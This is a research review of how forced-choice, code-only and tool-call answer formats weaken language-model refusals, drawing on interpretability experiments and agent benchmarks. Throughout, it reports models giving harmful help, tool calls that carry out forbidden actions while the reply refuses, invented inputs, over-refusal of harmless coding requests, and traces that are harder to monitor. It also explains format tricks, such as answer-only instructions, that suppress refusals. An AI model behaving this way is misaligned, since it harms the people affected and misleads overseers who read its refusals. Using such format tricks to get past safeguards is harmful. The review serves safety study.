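Scoring may explain some of the English gap, because with thinking off the model may more often have replied with a bare letter, which doesn't count. The gap nearly disappears in the last row, where the prompt required an explanation from both versions. Even if scoring explains the whole gap, thinking protected the model very little. In every forced-choice format, more than half of its answers with thinking on were harmful, compared with 5% or less for open questions.

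Ri, Panigrahi and Arora found something similar in free text, where thinking made Qwen3-8B more willing to help with both harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3-8B is small, and a larger model might make better use of its reasoning. The forced-choice format also made it harder for reasoning to lead to a refusal, since a model that concluded it should refuse would still have had to disobey the format.

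### Questions with no right answer

Reasoning does help with another kind of bad question, one whose listed answers are all wrong. The main source, *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024), reports two experiments, and the two 2026 papers on forced choice each accurately describe a different one. Epifantsev and colleagues cite the paper as showing that models trained on human preferences fail to abstain, while Chen and colleagues say that models in its safety test mostly refuse.

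The larger experiment used sums and exam questions. A model might be given "What is 59 + 63?" with 117 and 123 as the only options and an instruction to respond solely with A or B. A good answer would be that neither is correct, or 122. GPT-4o answered every sum correctly when the right answer was listed, but always picked a wrong option when it wasn't. Claude 3 Opus objected to 2.5% of these sums and Llama-3.1-405B to 42.5%.

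Training often made models less likely to object. Qwen2-Math-7B objected 99% of the time before preference training and 16% afterwards. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, but then rose to 100% after preference training, so training doesn't always reduce objections.

The safety experiment had only 50 questions, about everyday matters such as how to use household bleach or put out a small grease fire. Each question offered two options, both dangerous. GPT-4o rejected both in 88% of cases, and in 68% when the prompt also required it to choose exactly one. The corresponding rates for Llama-3.1-405B were 96% and 82%.

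The bleach questions are harmless requests with bad answer options. A model that rejects the options is correcting a mistake and can still help the user by giving the right advice. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the request itself was harmful and the options were plausible ways to carry it out. High rejection rates on the bleach questions therefore don't conflict with the low refusal rates in that experiment.

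Góral and colleagues found two ways to make models object more often to the wrong sums. One was telling them to think step by step, which led to large improvements in a test of four models. The other was deleting the instruction to respond solely with A or B. In a test of whether models were merely deferring to authority, this deletion raised objections from 9% to 84%. Even with a prompt that obliged the model to pick an option, it raised them from 0% to 95%.

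Deleting that instruction lets the model work out the sum, but it also lets the model write "neither," so the test can't show whether the instruction had kept the model from reasoning or only from objecting. A model can also reason correctly and still choose a wrong option. In one recorded answer, Claude 3 Haiku, told to think step by step about 59 + 63, correctly worked out 122 and then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is B. 123."

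The background paper *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers a possible reason. It proposes that a model compares the options and picks the best one, even if it wouldn't call any of them right. Working through a sum step by step can reveal that none of the options is correct. But several options may be correct for a harmful how-to question, so reasoning about which one is best doesn't lead the model to consider whether to answer at all.

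### Reading a model layer by layer

Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so the options were not designed to exclude an acceptable choice. They also made an open version of every question by removing the options and, in about 23% of cases, rewording the question.

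With thinking off, Llama-3.1-8B refused the open questions about 10% of the time over repeated runs, and Qwen3-8B about 1%. In multiple-choice form, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama usually refused in open form. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused, so its refusals didn't come from ignorance. A high score on this benchmark is therefore evidence of what a model knows, but little evidence of whether it would share that knowledge when asked.

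The researchers used a tuned lens to follow the answer as it forms. Each layer of a language model adds something to the activations passing through it, and the model turns them into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. A tuned lens estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer.

The older "logit lens" applied the model's final conversion directly to the earlier activations. This often gave nonsense, because different layers represent the same information in different ways. In two of the models that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, examined, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had last read. Their solution adds a learned correction for each layer ℓ:

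p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ convert it to the form that the final layer uses. The function norm rescales the result, W is the model's table for scoring every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, to bring p_ℓ as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

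The lens therefore learns to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the features in the model's activations that most affected the lens tended to change the model's output a lot too, which suggests that the lens relies on information the model itself uses.

For refusals, Epifantsev and colleagues tracked the probability of a typical opening word. For Llama, this word was "I," as in "I can't." It began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other open answers. The table shows the layer at which each signal appeared, counting from the start of the model.

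| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely (multiple choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal opening becomes likely (open question) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |
| Refusal direction is clearest | Layer 11 | Layer 16 |

The answer letter emerges abruptly over a few layers, while a refusal builds up gradually over many. In the multiple-choice version, the probability of a refusal opening stays close to zero throughout, even for questions that Llama usually refuses when they are open-ended. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the model selects a letter before a refusal can form.

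Two details complicate this picture of a race. In open questions, the refusal signal starts to rise at layer 11, before the letter would appear, so a letter wins by finishing sooner, not by starting sooner. The researchers also trained a separate lens for each format. The model nearly always answers multiple-choice prompts with a letter, so a lens trained only on those prompts will have learned to give "I" almost no probability. This may partly explain the flat refusal line.

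### A weaker refusal signal

The refusal direction provides a check that doesn't depend on the lens. Epifantsev and colleagues built one in the way described earlier and measured how closely the activations h for each question pointed along the direction r:

cos(h, r) = (h · r) ÷ (|h| × |r|)

A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. At layer 11 of Llama, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored about 0.035, roughly a third as much and close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. A set of plainly harmful prompts reached 0.34, so the open questions produced only a moderate signal.

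A cosine with the refusal direction can fall because the activations contain less of that direction or more of everything else, such as information about the options. Even so, if the model had been just as ready to refuse and had only lacked an answer letter for refusing, we would expect the refusal signal to remain in its activations. In Llama, most of the signal was already missing by layer 11. Qwen showed a similar but much weaker pattern, measured on few refused questions.

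The researchers then tested whether choosing a letter suppresses refusals. They ranked Llama's attention heads by how strongly each raised the scores of the letters A to D, then disabled the top ten. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal opening rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten randomly chosen heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

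This is causal evidence that some of the heads that favour a letter also suppress the opening of a refusal. They explain only a small part of the effect, because with them disabled, Llama still chose the correct letter far more often than it began a refusal. The disabled heads are in layers 24 to 31, so something else must have already weakened the refusal signal by layer 11.

The result also depends on the model and the prompt. It didn't appear in Qwen, or in tests where a system prompt told the model to output only a letter. The second failure matters because that instruction is what makes the choice forced.

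### The answer-only instruction

The most useful result for developers comes from a simpler experiment. Epifantsev and colleagues kept the question and its four options the same and changed only the instructions. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form.

With only the question and options in the prompt, the probability of the refusal opening was about 0.5. Adding a sentence that said this was a multiple-choice question with one correct answer left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with only the letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings of the instruction had much the same effect, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Qwen, too, committed to a letter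 only when the prompt included the instruction.

The options were present throughout, so they can't account for this drop. Chen and colleagues found that harmful options matter a great deal, but their options were harmful plans, and they measured whether the model endorsed one. The options in WMDP are mostly facts, and the outcome here was whether the model began to refuse. An answer-only instruction can discourage refusal, and a list of harmful plans can supply what the model says instead.

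The experiment used no constrained decoding, so Llama could have written "I can't" at any time. A developer of the personnel program could therefore lose many refusals just by telling the model to return only an employee code, even without software to enforce the instruction. The number of lost refusals is uncertain because both models are small, the questions come from a single benchmark, and asking for a hazardous fact differs from asking the model to accuse a colleague.

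### Which kind of suppression this is

Forced choice clearly suppresses refusals in the loose sense that models give harmful help they would have withheld in free text, but the evidence that it does so by reducing deliberation is weak. In the WMDP experiments, neither model wrote a reasoning trace in either format. Llama's refusals of open questions nearly always began with the first word, so the forced-choice letter replaced a refusal that had no written reasoning before it. Qwen3-8B still complied when Chen and colleagues gave it a reasoning trace.

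The lack of an option to refuse explains more of the harmful compliance than the lack of room to reason. When Chen and colleagues added such an option, GPT-4o's harmful compliance on the English questions fell from 34% to 1%, although Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 70% to 65%. GPT-4o could evidently recognise the problem without extra room to reason. But the option itself may have prompted some of these refusals, as a fifth code might in the personnel program.

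Llama's results fit better with a competing tendency to give a valid answer. Its refusal signal was weak well before the output, and adding a refusal option barely helped. The signal was measured on hazardous-knowledge questions and the refusal option was tested on harmful how-to questions, so the link between them is an inference. Safety training that concentrated on open conversation could also have produced the weak signal. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that has rarely seen refusals in multiple-choice exercises has learned little that would counter the instruction to pick a letter.

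Reasoning models could still deliberate without any effect on their answers. Claude 3 Haiku did something similar with a sum, but Chen and colleagues didn't report what Qwen3-8B wrote in its traces before it chose a harmful option. If those traces contain objections, the model deliberated and the answer format overrode the result. If they only compare the options, the format changed what the model deliberated about, even though it left plenty of room to write.

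## Code as the required output

A program gives a model much more room to write than an answer letter does. Suppose the manager, instead of asking which employee is lying, asks for a Python function that reads the four absence records and returns the code for the employee who is lying. The manager tells the model to reply only with Python code. The model could write hundreds of tokens and put its doubts in comments. If it declined to answer the same question in the chat window but now writes a function that names someone, there are at least three possible reasons.

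The instruction to write code may have removed the sentences in which the model would have evaluated the request. Or the model may have been about to refuse, but code has no customary way to express a refusal. Or its safety training may have used mostly prose, so its tendency to refuse doesn't carry over to code.

The last of these is an example of mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input or output that its safety training didn't cover. A model can learn to program well from training data that contains almost no examples of someone refusing a programming task. Wang, Teng and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for unsafe multiple-choice answers.

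### What should happen with thinking on

A reasoning trace lets the model deliberate even when its answer must be code, so turning thinking on tests the first explanation. Telling the model how to decline in code tests the second.

| Explanation | Thinking on, no other change | Thinking off, but the prompt describes how to decline in code |
|---|---|---|
| No room to reason | Most refusals return | Little change |
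| No customary way to decline | The trace contains objections, but the answer is still a working program | Most refusals return |
| Mismatched generalisation | Refusals return only if the trace discusses the request as it would in prose | Little change, unless the description itself prompts the model to refuse |

The prediction for mismatched generalisation is the least certain because the trace is usually prose. A model might begin its trace by describing what the program is for, which could activate its safety training, or it might start with which library to use and how to loop over the records. A recovery with thinking on would therefore fit both a lack of room to deliberate and mismatched generalisation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train the model on refusals written in code. If refusals then returned with thinking off, the lack of a trace couldn't have been the main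 obstacle.

Reading the traces would help, but not with every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its trace. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If such a trace contained no objection, that would be weaker evidence that the model hadn't recognised the problem.

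Thinking usually did little to restore refusals in free text or under forced choice, so it may not restore most of them in code either. However, those experiments didn't require models to answer in code.

### What a refusal looks like in code

A model that keeps to the code-only instruction can still decline in several ways. In the personnel program, they might look like this.

| Form | Example | What happens when the program runs |
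|---|---|---|
| Comment | `# Absence records can't show who is lying` | Nothing, because Python ignores comments |
| Raised error | `raise ValueError("Records can't show this")` | The program stops and displays the message, unless other code catches the error |
| Empty function | `pass` | The function returns no employee code |
| Partial program | A function that counts absences but names nobody | The manager gets the counts without an accusation |

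These forms differ in how clearly they show the user that the model has declined. A user who runs the code without reading it won't see the comment. An empty function can mislead, since the rest of the software might treat the missing code as a finding that nobody is lying.

Code can express a refusal, but it has no convention that makes one easy to recognise. Programmers usually use errors to report wrong input, and Python's `NotImplementedError` usually marks a part that someone still has to write. A model that uses either one to refuse leaves the user unsure whether it objected to the task or just didn't finish it.

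When only part of a requested program is harmful, a model could write the legitimate functions and omit the harmful one, which is often the most useful way to refuse. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 doing something similar with fiction in its election tests. A user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, and the model helped with the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story.

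Automatic scoring can go wrong with all of these. A search for phrases such as "I cannot," like the one Epifantsev and colleagues used for free text, would find a comment with those words but miss an empty function. It could also count a complete, harmful program as a refusal if it contained a comment such as "I cannot verify these dates." If the scoring software extracts the code and strips out the comments before passing it to a judge model, the judge won't see even a clearly worded refusal.

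In a hypothetical test, a model refuses 50 of 100 requests when it can reply in prose. When it must reply in code, it refuses 20 in prose despite the instruction and returns an empty function for another 30. A scorer that searches only for prose refusals would report a drop from 50 to 20, although the model declined just as often. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often scorers miss refusals in code.

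Running the code would show what it does, but this is risky with a malicious program and doesn't settle whether the model refused. A program that fails because of a typing error does no harm, but it isn't a refusal.

A judge also has to read the whole response. In another of Anthropic's election tests, a user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining but also described in prose how someone could construct such a list, which Anthropic acknowledges could make the task easier. In code, the equivalent would be an empty function with a detailed plan in the comments. A scorer that checked only whether the function worked would mark this response as safe.

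### Safety training in prose

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) finds that requiring a model to answer in code can weaken its refusals. One common kind of safety training teaches a model to prefer the better of two replies. The paper points out that the better reply is usually a refusal in prose and the worse one a harmful completion, so this training hardly covers safe behaviour in code. It also finds that safety training that includes code can restore refusals.

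The recovery is good evidence that the gap in training matters. However, this training also gives the model a safe way to respond in code, so it would help even if the original problem had been the lack of a standard way to decline. We therefore can't tell from the recovery which of the two caused the failure.

Research on emergent misalignment provides more indirect evidence that what a model learns in one format can affect how it behaves in that format. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in response to unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code and then asked them questions unrelated to programming. The models gave misaligned answers more often when they had to reply in a code-like or JSON template.

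The more likely explanation for this is that the template resembles the code on which the model learned to do harm, and so brings out the same behaviour. Lost deliberation is an unlikely explanation, because an ordinary chat model doesn't need to reason at length to avoid a harmful answer to a standard test question such as "How do I make a quick buck?" If the template did harm by removing deliberation, it should also worsen the answers of a model that never had the insecure-code training, whereas if it works by association, it should have little effect on that model.

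Later work on the training data also fits association. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing only the format of the prompts in several training datasets could greatly affect how well the training produced misalignment. The paper also compared the activation directions that correspond to misalignment after training on different datasets. In the model Olmo, the direction from insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04 with the one from bad medical advice, so they were almost unrelated, and 0.18 with the one from bad financial advice. Misalignment learned from insecure code is therefore not simply the same change that bad advice produces, though these figures come from one model.

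Prior training on code seems to matter as well. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code has produced emergent misalignment only in the coder variants, which specialise in programming. The link between code and harm may form more easily in a model already trained heavily on code, or the other variants may not have learned enough from the insecure examples for any effect to appear.

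The same paper presents its test questions both in free form and in a template, and it excludes answers that fall within the subject of the extra training. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice would be expected to give bad advice about making money quickly, so that answer wouldn't show that the misbehaviour had spread. Templates raise a similar problem for models trained on insecure code, because a code-like template brings the answer to even an everyday question closer to the training domain. Some of the increase may therefore be the trained behaviour appearing in a familiar setting.

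Any comparison between templates and free text also depends on how researchers score it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that emergent misalignment rates depend on the questions, judge and thresholds used, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment. A template that makes a weakened model write nonsense could look like one that makes it malicious. Domingues and colleagues therefore measure eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, along with capability, coherence and refusal. Across 8 open models and 13 training datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

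Emergent misalignment involves models trained on harmful examples, so the template result can't show why an ordinary model refuses less in code. But it makes mismatched generalisation a more plausible explanation. If harmful behaviour learned in code appears more readily in code-like answers, refusals learned in prose may appear less readily in such answers.

### Refusal rates for malicious coding requests

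Current models refuse most openly malicious programming requests, at least in the companies' own tests. Anthropic tested its models as Claude Code, a coding agent that works with files and runs commands. It used 61 malicious requests, such as for help with malware, and 61 that were harmless or had legitimate uses, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each model received every request ten times. The table also includes a separate test of whether the models refused 112 malicious tasks that involved operating a computer.

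| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious coding requests but the most malicious computer tasks, so a model's refusal rate in one kind of agent doesn't reliably predict its rate in another. The coding result is also based on few distinct requests. Opus 5 refused about 41 fewer of the 610 malicious runs than Mythos 5.1, and four requests that Opus 5 answered every time could account for almost all of the difference.

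The permitted requests test whether a model refuses just because a request mentions hacking. Sonnet 5 completed the fewest of them. Anthropic reports that it refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses too many harmless ones.

The coding test used Claude Code's normal system prompt and left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic may apply in its products. The rates therefore mostly reflect the model's own decisions. Anthropic doesn't report the thinking setting for this test. The Mythos models probably wrote reasoning traces, since Anthropic ran the computer tasks on them only with thinking on. For Opus and Sonnet, the computer-task rates are averages of runs with and without thinking, so they don't show how the rates differ between the two.

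OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques for the improvement. The similarity to Anthropic's 90% is a coincidence, because OpenAI's requests were designed to get around refusals, while Anthropic's were simply malicious coding requests.

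Companies also choose different reasoning settings for safety tests. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, which account for most usage, and capabilities at the highest. A safety score from this setup measures the model's behavior with little deliberation, but not whether more deliberation would change its refusals.

Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

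None of these refusal rates isolates the effect of code-only output. A coding agent can normally reply in prose, so Claude could refuse malicious requests that way. A model with a high refusal rate in Claude Code could still refuse much less often when it is allowed to return only a program.

No available evidence separates the three explanations. An experiment to do so would need to give one model the same malicious coding requests in prose and code-only conditions, with thinking on and off, and with and without an explanation of how to decline in code. It would also need a second version of the model with safety training in code, and a scorer that recognises an empty function as a possible refusal. Anthropic already runs Opus and Sonnet with and without thinking on its computer tasks, so reporting those two rates separately would be an easy first step.

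## Tool calls

A tool call usually runs as soon as the model writes it, before anyone reads the reply, whereas a program the model writes does nothing until someone runs it. Suppose the personnel program gives the model a tool that places a formal warning on an employee's file, and the manager asks it to deal with whoever is faking sick days. The model answers that absence records can't show who is lying, but in the same turn it calls the tool with employee code 3. Anyone reading only the answer would count it as a refusal, even though the call placed a warning on employee 3's file.

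### From function schema to action

The scaffold (the program around the model) offers tools to the model by adding a schema for each function to the prompt. The schema gives the function's name, purpose and inputs. The model can answer in prose or write a call in the format it learned in training, such as a function name and its inputs between two tags. The scaffold finds the call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model can then make another call or write its final answer.

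The lack of a decline option explained much of the harmful compliance under forced choice, but it can't explain harmful tool calls when calling is optional, because the model can then decline in prose.

A turn can contain both prose and a call, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | No harmful call | Harmful call |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses in words | A full refusal | Words and action disagree |
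| Model doesn't refuse in words | It may still give harmful help in prose | Full compliance |

A model can give a harmful reply without calling a tool, and this outcome is easy to overlook. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages. Mistral-7B used it for only 8% of harmful requests, but 64.5% of its replies without a call were harmful.

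Whether a tool call is harmful often depends on its inputs. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) includes a tool that retrieves patient records. A call to it breaks the paper's rules if the model turns on the input that requests protected health information. Software can check such inputs, so scoring an action can be more objective than scoring a refusal in prose.

### Counting refusals and actions together

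AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2025) was an early benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with tools. It scores how often a model refuses and how much of the harmful task it completes. As Cartagena and Teixeira point out in *Mind the GAP* (2026), it doesn't report how often a model does both in the same run. If a model refuses in half of its runs and completes the harmful task in half, those could be the same runs or entirely different ones.

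AgentHarm's way of counting refusals makes this worse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, describes a judge model that reads the text of the agent's messages. A run counts as refused if any message is a refusal, even if the agent had already made harmful calls.

Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, of which two were plain requests and five used known techniques for getting around refusals. The models produced 17,420 usable runs, 3,887 of which used legitimate requests as a control.

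They score the final text and the calls separately. The text is safe if it contains a refusal and reveals none of the personal data planted in the tools. The calls are safe if the model never attempts a forbidden one. A run shows what they call a GAP if

GAP = (text is safe) and (at least one forbidden call)

When the system prompt told the models to check authorisation before calling any tool, 219 of the roughly 4,500 harmful runs (about 5%) still showed a GAP. These included runs from all six models, and in 167 of them the model made exactly one forbidden call.

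The share of text refusals that came with a forbidden call is a better measure of how far to trust a refusal. GPT-5.2 had the highest share, under a prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in text in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5's share under the same prompt was 7%.

Some of these runs are less contradictory than they appear. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, which the model writes after its last call, so a model could have opened a patient's file, read it and then declined to pass on the contents. Opening the file would still be a violation, but the refusal would have kept the data from the user. In the personnel program, reading the absence records before declining to accuse anyone would do little damage, while issuing a warning before declining would do much more.

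### Prompt wording and blocked calls

The wording of the system prompt had a large effect. The table shows the share of harmful runs in which each model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
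| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The difference between a model's scores under its best and worst prompts ranged from 21 points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 under only one of these prompts could badly misjudge its safety.

DeepSeek was the only model that did better when the prompt encouraged tool use. It made no tool calls in 35% of those runs, compared with 7% under the neutral prompt, and a run without calls counts as safe. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain why the encouragement had the opposite effect.

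They also attribute much of Claude's lead to tool avoidance, since it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs under the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11–24% of the time. But making no call is also the right response to a forbidden request. Leaving out the runs without calls removes many of Claude's refusals, so the narrower range doesn't show that the models are equally unsafe.

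Cartagena and Teixeira also tested whether blocking forbidden calls deters models from attempting them. They found no significant effect in any of the six models, though they could have missed one smaller than 10–13 points. The design almost guaranteed this result, because a run counted as unsafe from its first forbidden call and the model had no warning of the blocking until software denied that call. A fair test of deterrence would announce the blocking in advance or count further attempts after the first denial. With the neutral prompt, blocking did reduce the share of runs that leaked personal data to users, by 6 to 31 points depending on the model.

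### The same request in chat and with tools

*Mind the GAP* compares words and actions within a run. Gupta and colleagues instead compare what a model does with a request in ordinary chat and with tools. They wrote each request in three matched versions: one for chat, one for a model with tools, and one that added pressure to comply. They tested five open models on 384 harmful triples from finance, healthcare, education and law. Their main measure is

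divergence = (requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. Dividing by the number of chat refusals means that a model doesn't look consistent or inconsistent just because it rarely refuses.

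| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence with tools | Unsafe calls reversed by restoring the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its actions. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Command R7B's divergence was low partly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

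Adding pressure raised the divergence to 66% in Qwen and 35% in Mistral, but left it unchanged in Llama and Command R7B and slightly lowered it in Gemma. Most of the divergence was therefore already present with ordinary tool prompts.

In one transcript, Gemma declined to retrieve a patient's record without authorisation, asked the user for the patient's ID, and called the retrieval tool in the same turn with an invented ID. In another, it wrote that it was only simulating a call and would not execute it, but the log contains a complete, forbidden call. Gemma may have written that call as an illustration, but a scaffold that runs every well-formed call would execute it anyway.

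### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the difference in the models' activations. They used a version of the refusal direction that contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, and measured how strongly each prompt activated it just before the model began its reply. This activation was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and did not change significantly in the fifth, Llama.

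A weaker signal also predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86 in the five models. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its value for the same request in chat. The last column of the table shows the percentage of unsafe calls this reversed. Gemma's 90% is based on only about 39 unsafe calls, and in the other four models most unsafe calls remained.

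Where the reset worked, the model usually stopped calling tools for that request instead of making a safe call. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than how safe the call is. In Mistral, strengthening the signal further, enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls, also removed about 90% of the calls for harmless requests.

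The direction is also an imperfect measure of refusal. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful requests in chat, when we would expect them to refuse fewer. Llama's results are unstable too. It made unsafe calls for 29% of harmful requests in the main test but for 45–61% in the follow-up experiments, while the other models' rates stayed fairly similar. The experiment supports only the modest conclusion that a weakened refusal signal contributes to some unsafe calls but does not explain most of them.

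### Tools or the wording of the request

The matched versions differ in wording as well as in the presence of tools, because only the tool versions mention tools, and they do so by name. Telling a model to use the warning tool on whoever is lying is closer to an order than asking it who is lying, and a model might follow the order even if tools by themselves made no difference.

Other evidence suggests that naming the tools isn't the main cause. Half of the prompts in *Mind the GAP* described a goal without naming a tool, and only GPT-5.2 behaved significantly differently between the two kinds of prompt. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared models with and without tools, using the same prompts and policies, in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Two models followed every rule when they could only write text, but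 broke rules in up to 85% of cases when they could carry out transactions.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) studied the steps between chat and action separately in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They used AgentHarm's harmful requests, except those that hint at a tool, and kept the wording fixed while changing only the surrounding instructions and tools. The table shows refusal rates for five of the eight open models they tested.

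| Model | Ordinary chat | Told it is an agent, but no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on refusals. Refusals fell once the tools were visible, even when the user's message asked for prose, and fell further when the message asked for a tool call. The system prompt in the third condition encouraged tool use, which conflicts with the request for prose. When the researchers removed that encouragement, refusals were still 6 to 39 points lower than in chat.

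The chat refusal rates overstate how well the models recognise harm. By the same definition of refusal, the eight models also refused 23–61% of the harmless versions of these tasks in ordinary chat. Some of the fall in refusals may therefore come from a general reluctance to do agent tasks that disappears when tools are present.

The scoring also differs. The researchers used a judge model to identify refusals in chat, but with tools they checked whether the model called the function the harmful task required. The tool-call check probably understates the fall in refusals, because a model that failed to make the call for an unrelated reason wouldn't count as complying.

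Most of these models are small or old. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested newer ones on harmful requests that came with an image. When the models could use tools to zoom in, label objects, read text or run code on the image, all eleven failed to refuse more often, by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points averaged over three benchmarks. The failure rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8% in GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% in Claude Opus 4.7.

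The effect is much smaller than in the other studies, but this study measured something different. The tools were harmless, and the researchers scored only the final answer, so the figures don't measure forbidden actions. They show that using tools can make a model more willing to give harmful help in ordinary prose.

### Deliberation, format or the pull to act

Three possible explanations for the difference between chat and tool use are relevant to the argument about formats. The tool setting may prevent the model from deliberating, its safety training may not have covered the format of tool calls, or having tools available may make the model more likely to use them.

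Lost deliberation is a poor explanation for Gupta and colleagues' results. They turned thinking off and gave the models no scratchpad in either the chat or the tool setting, so there was no reasoning trace in chat that adding tools could remove. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned thinking off wherever they could. These experiments show that refusals can fall without the loss of a reasoning trace, but they can't show whether a trace would have restored them.

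The models in *Mind the GAP* had room to think, with a budget of 4,096 tokens, but still made forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted 4,972 unsafe runs by searching for key phrases. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, Claude acknowledged a risk in its reasoning before going ahead. In one of these runs, it identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four sets of production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission.

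This deliberation didn't determine the output. The count of 222 is approximate, because nobody checked the key phrases against human judgement, and it includes only runs that ended badly. Claude attempted no forbidden call in most of its runs, and its reasoning may have helped in those runs.

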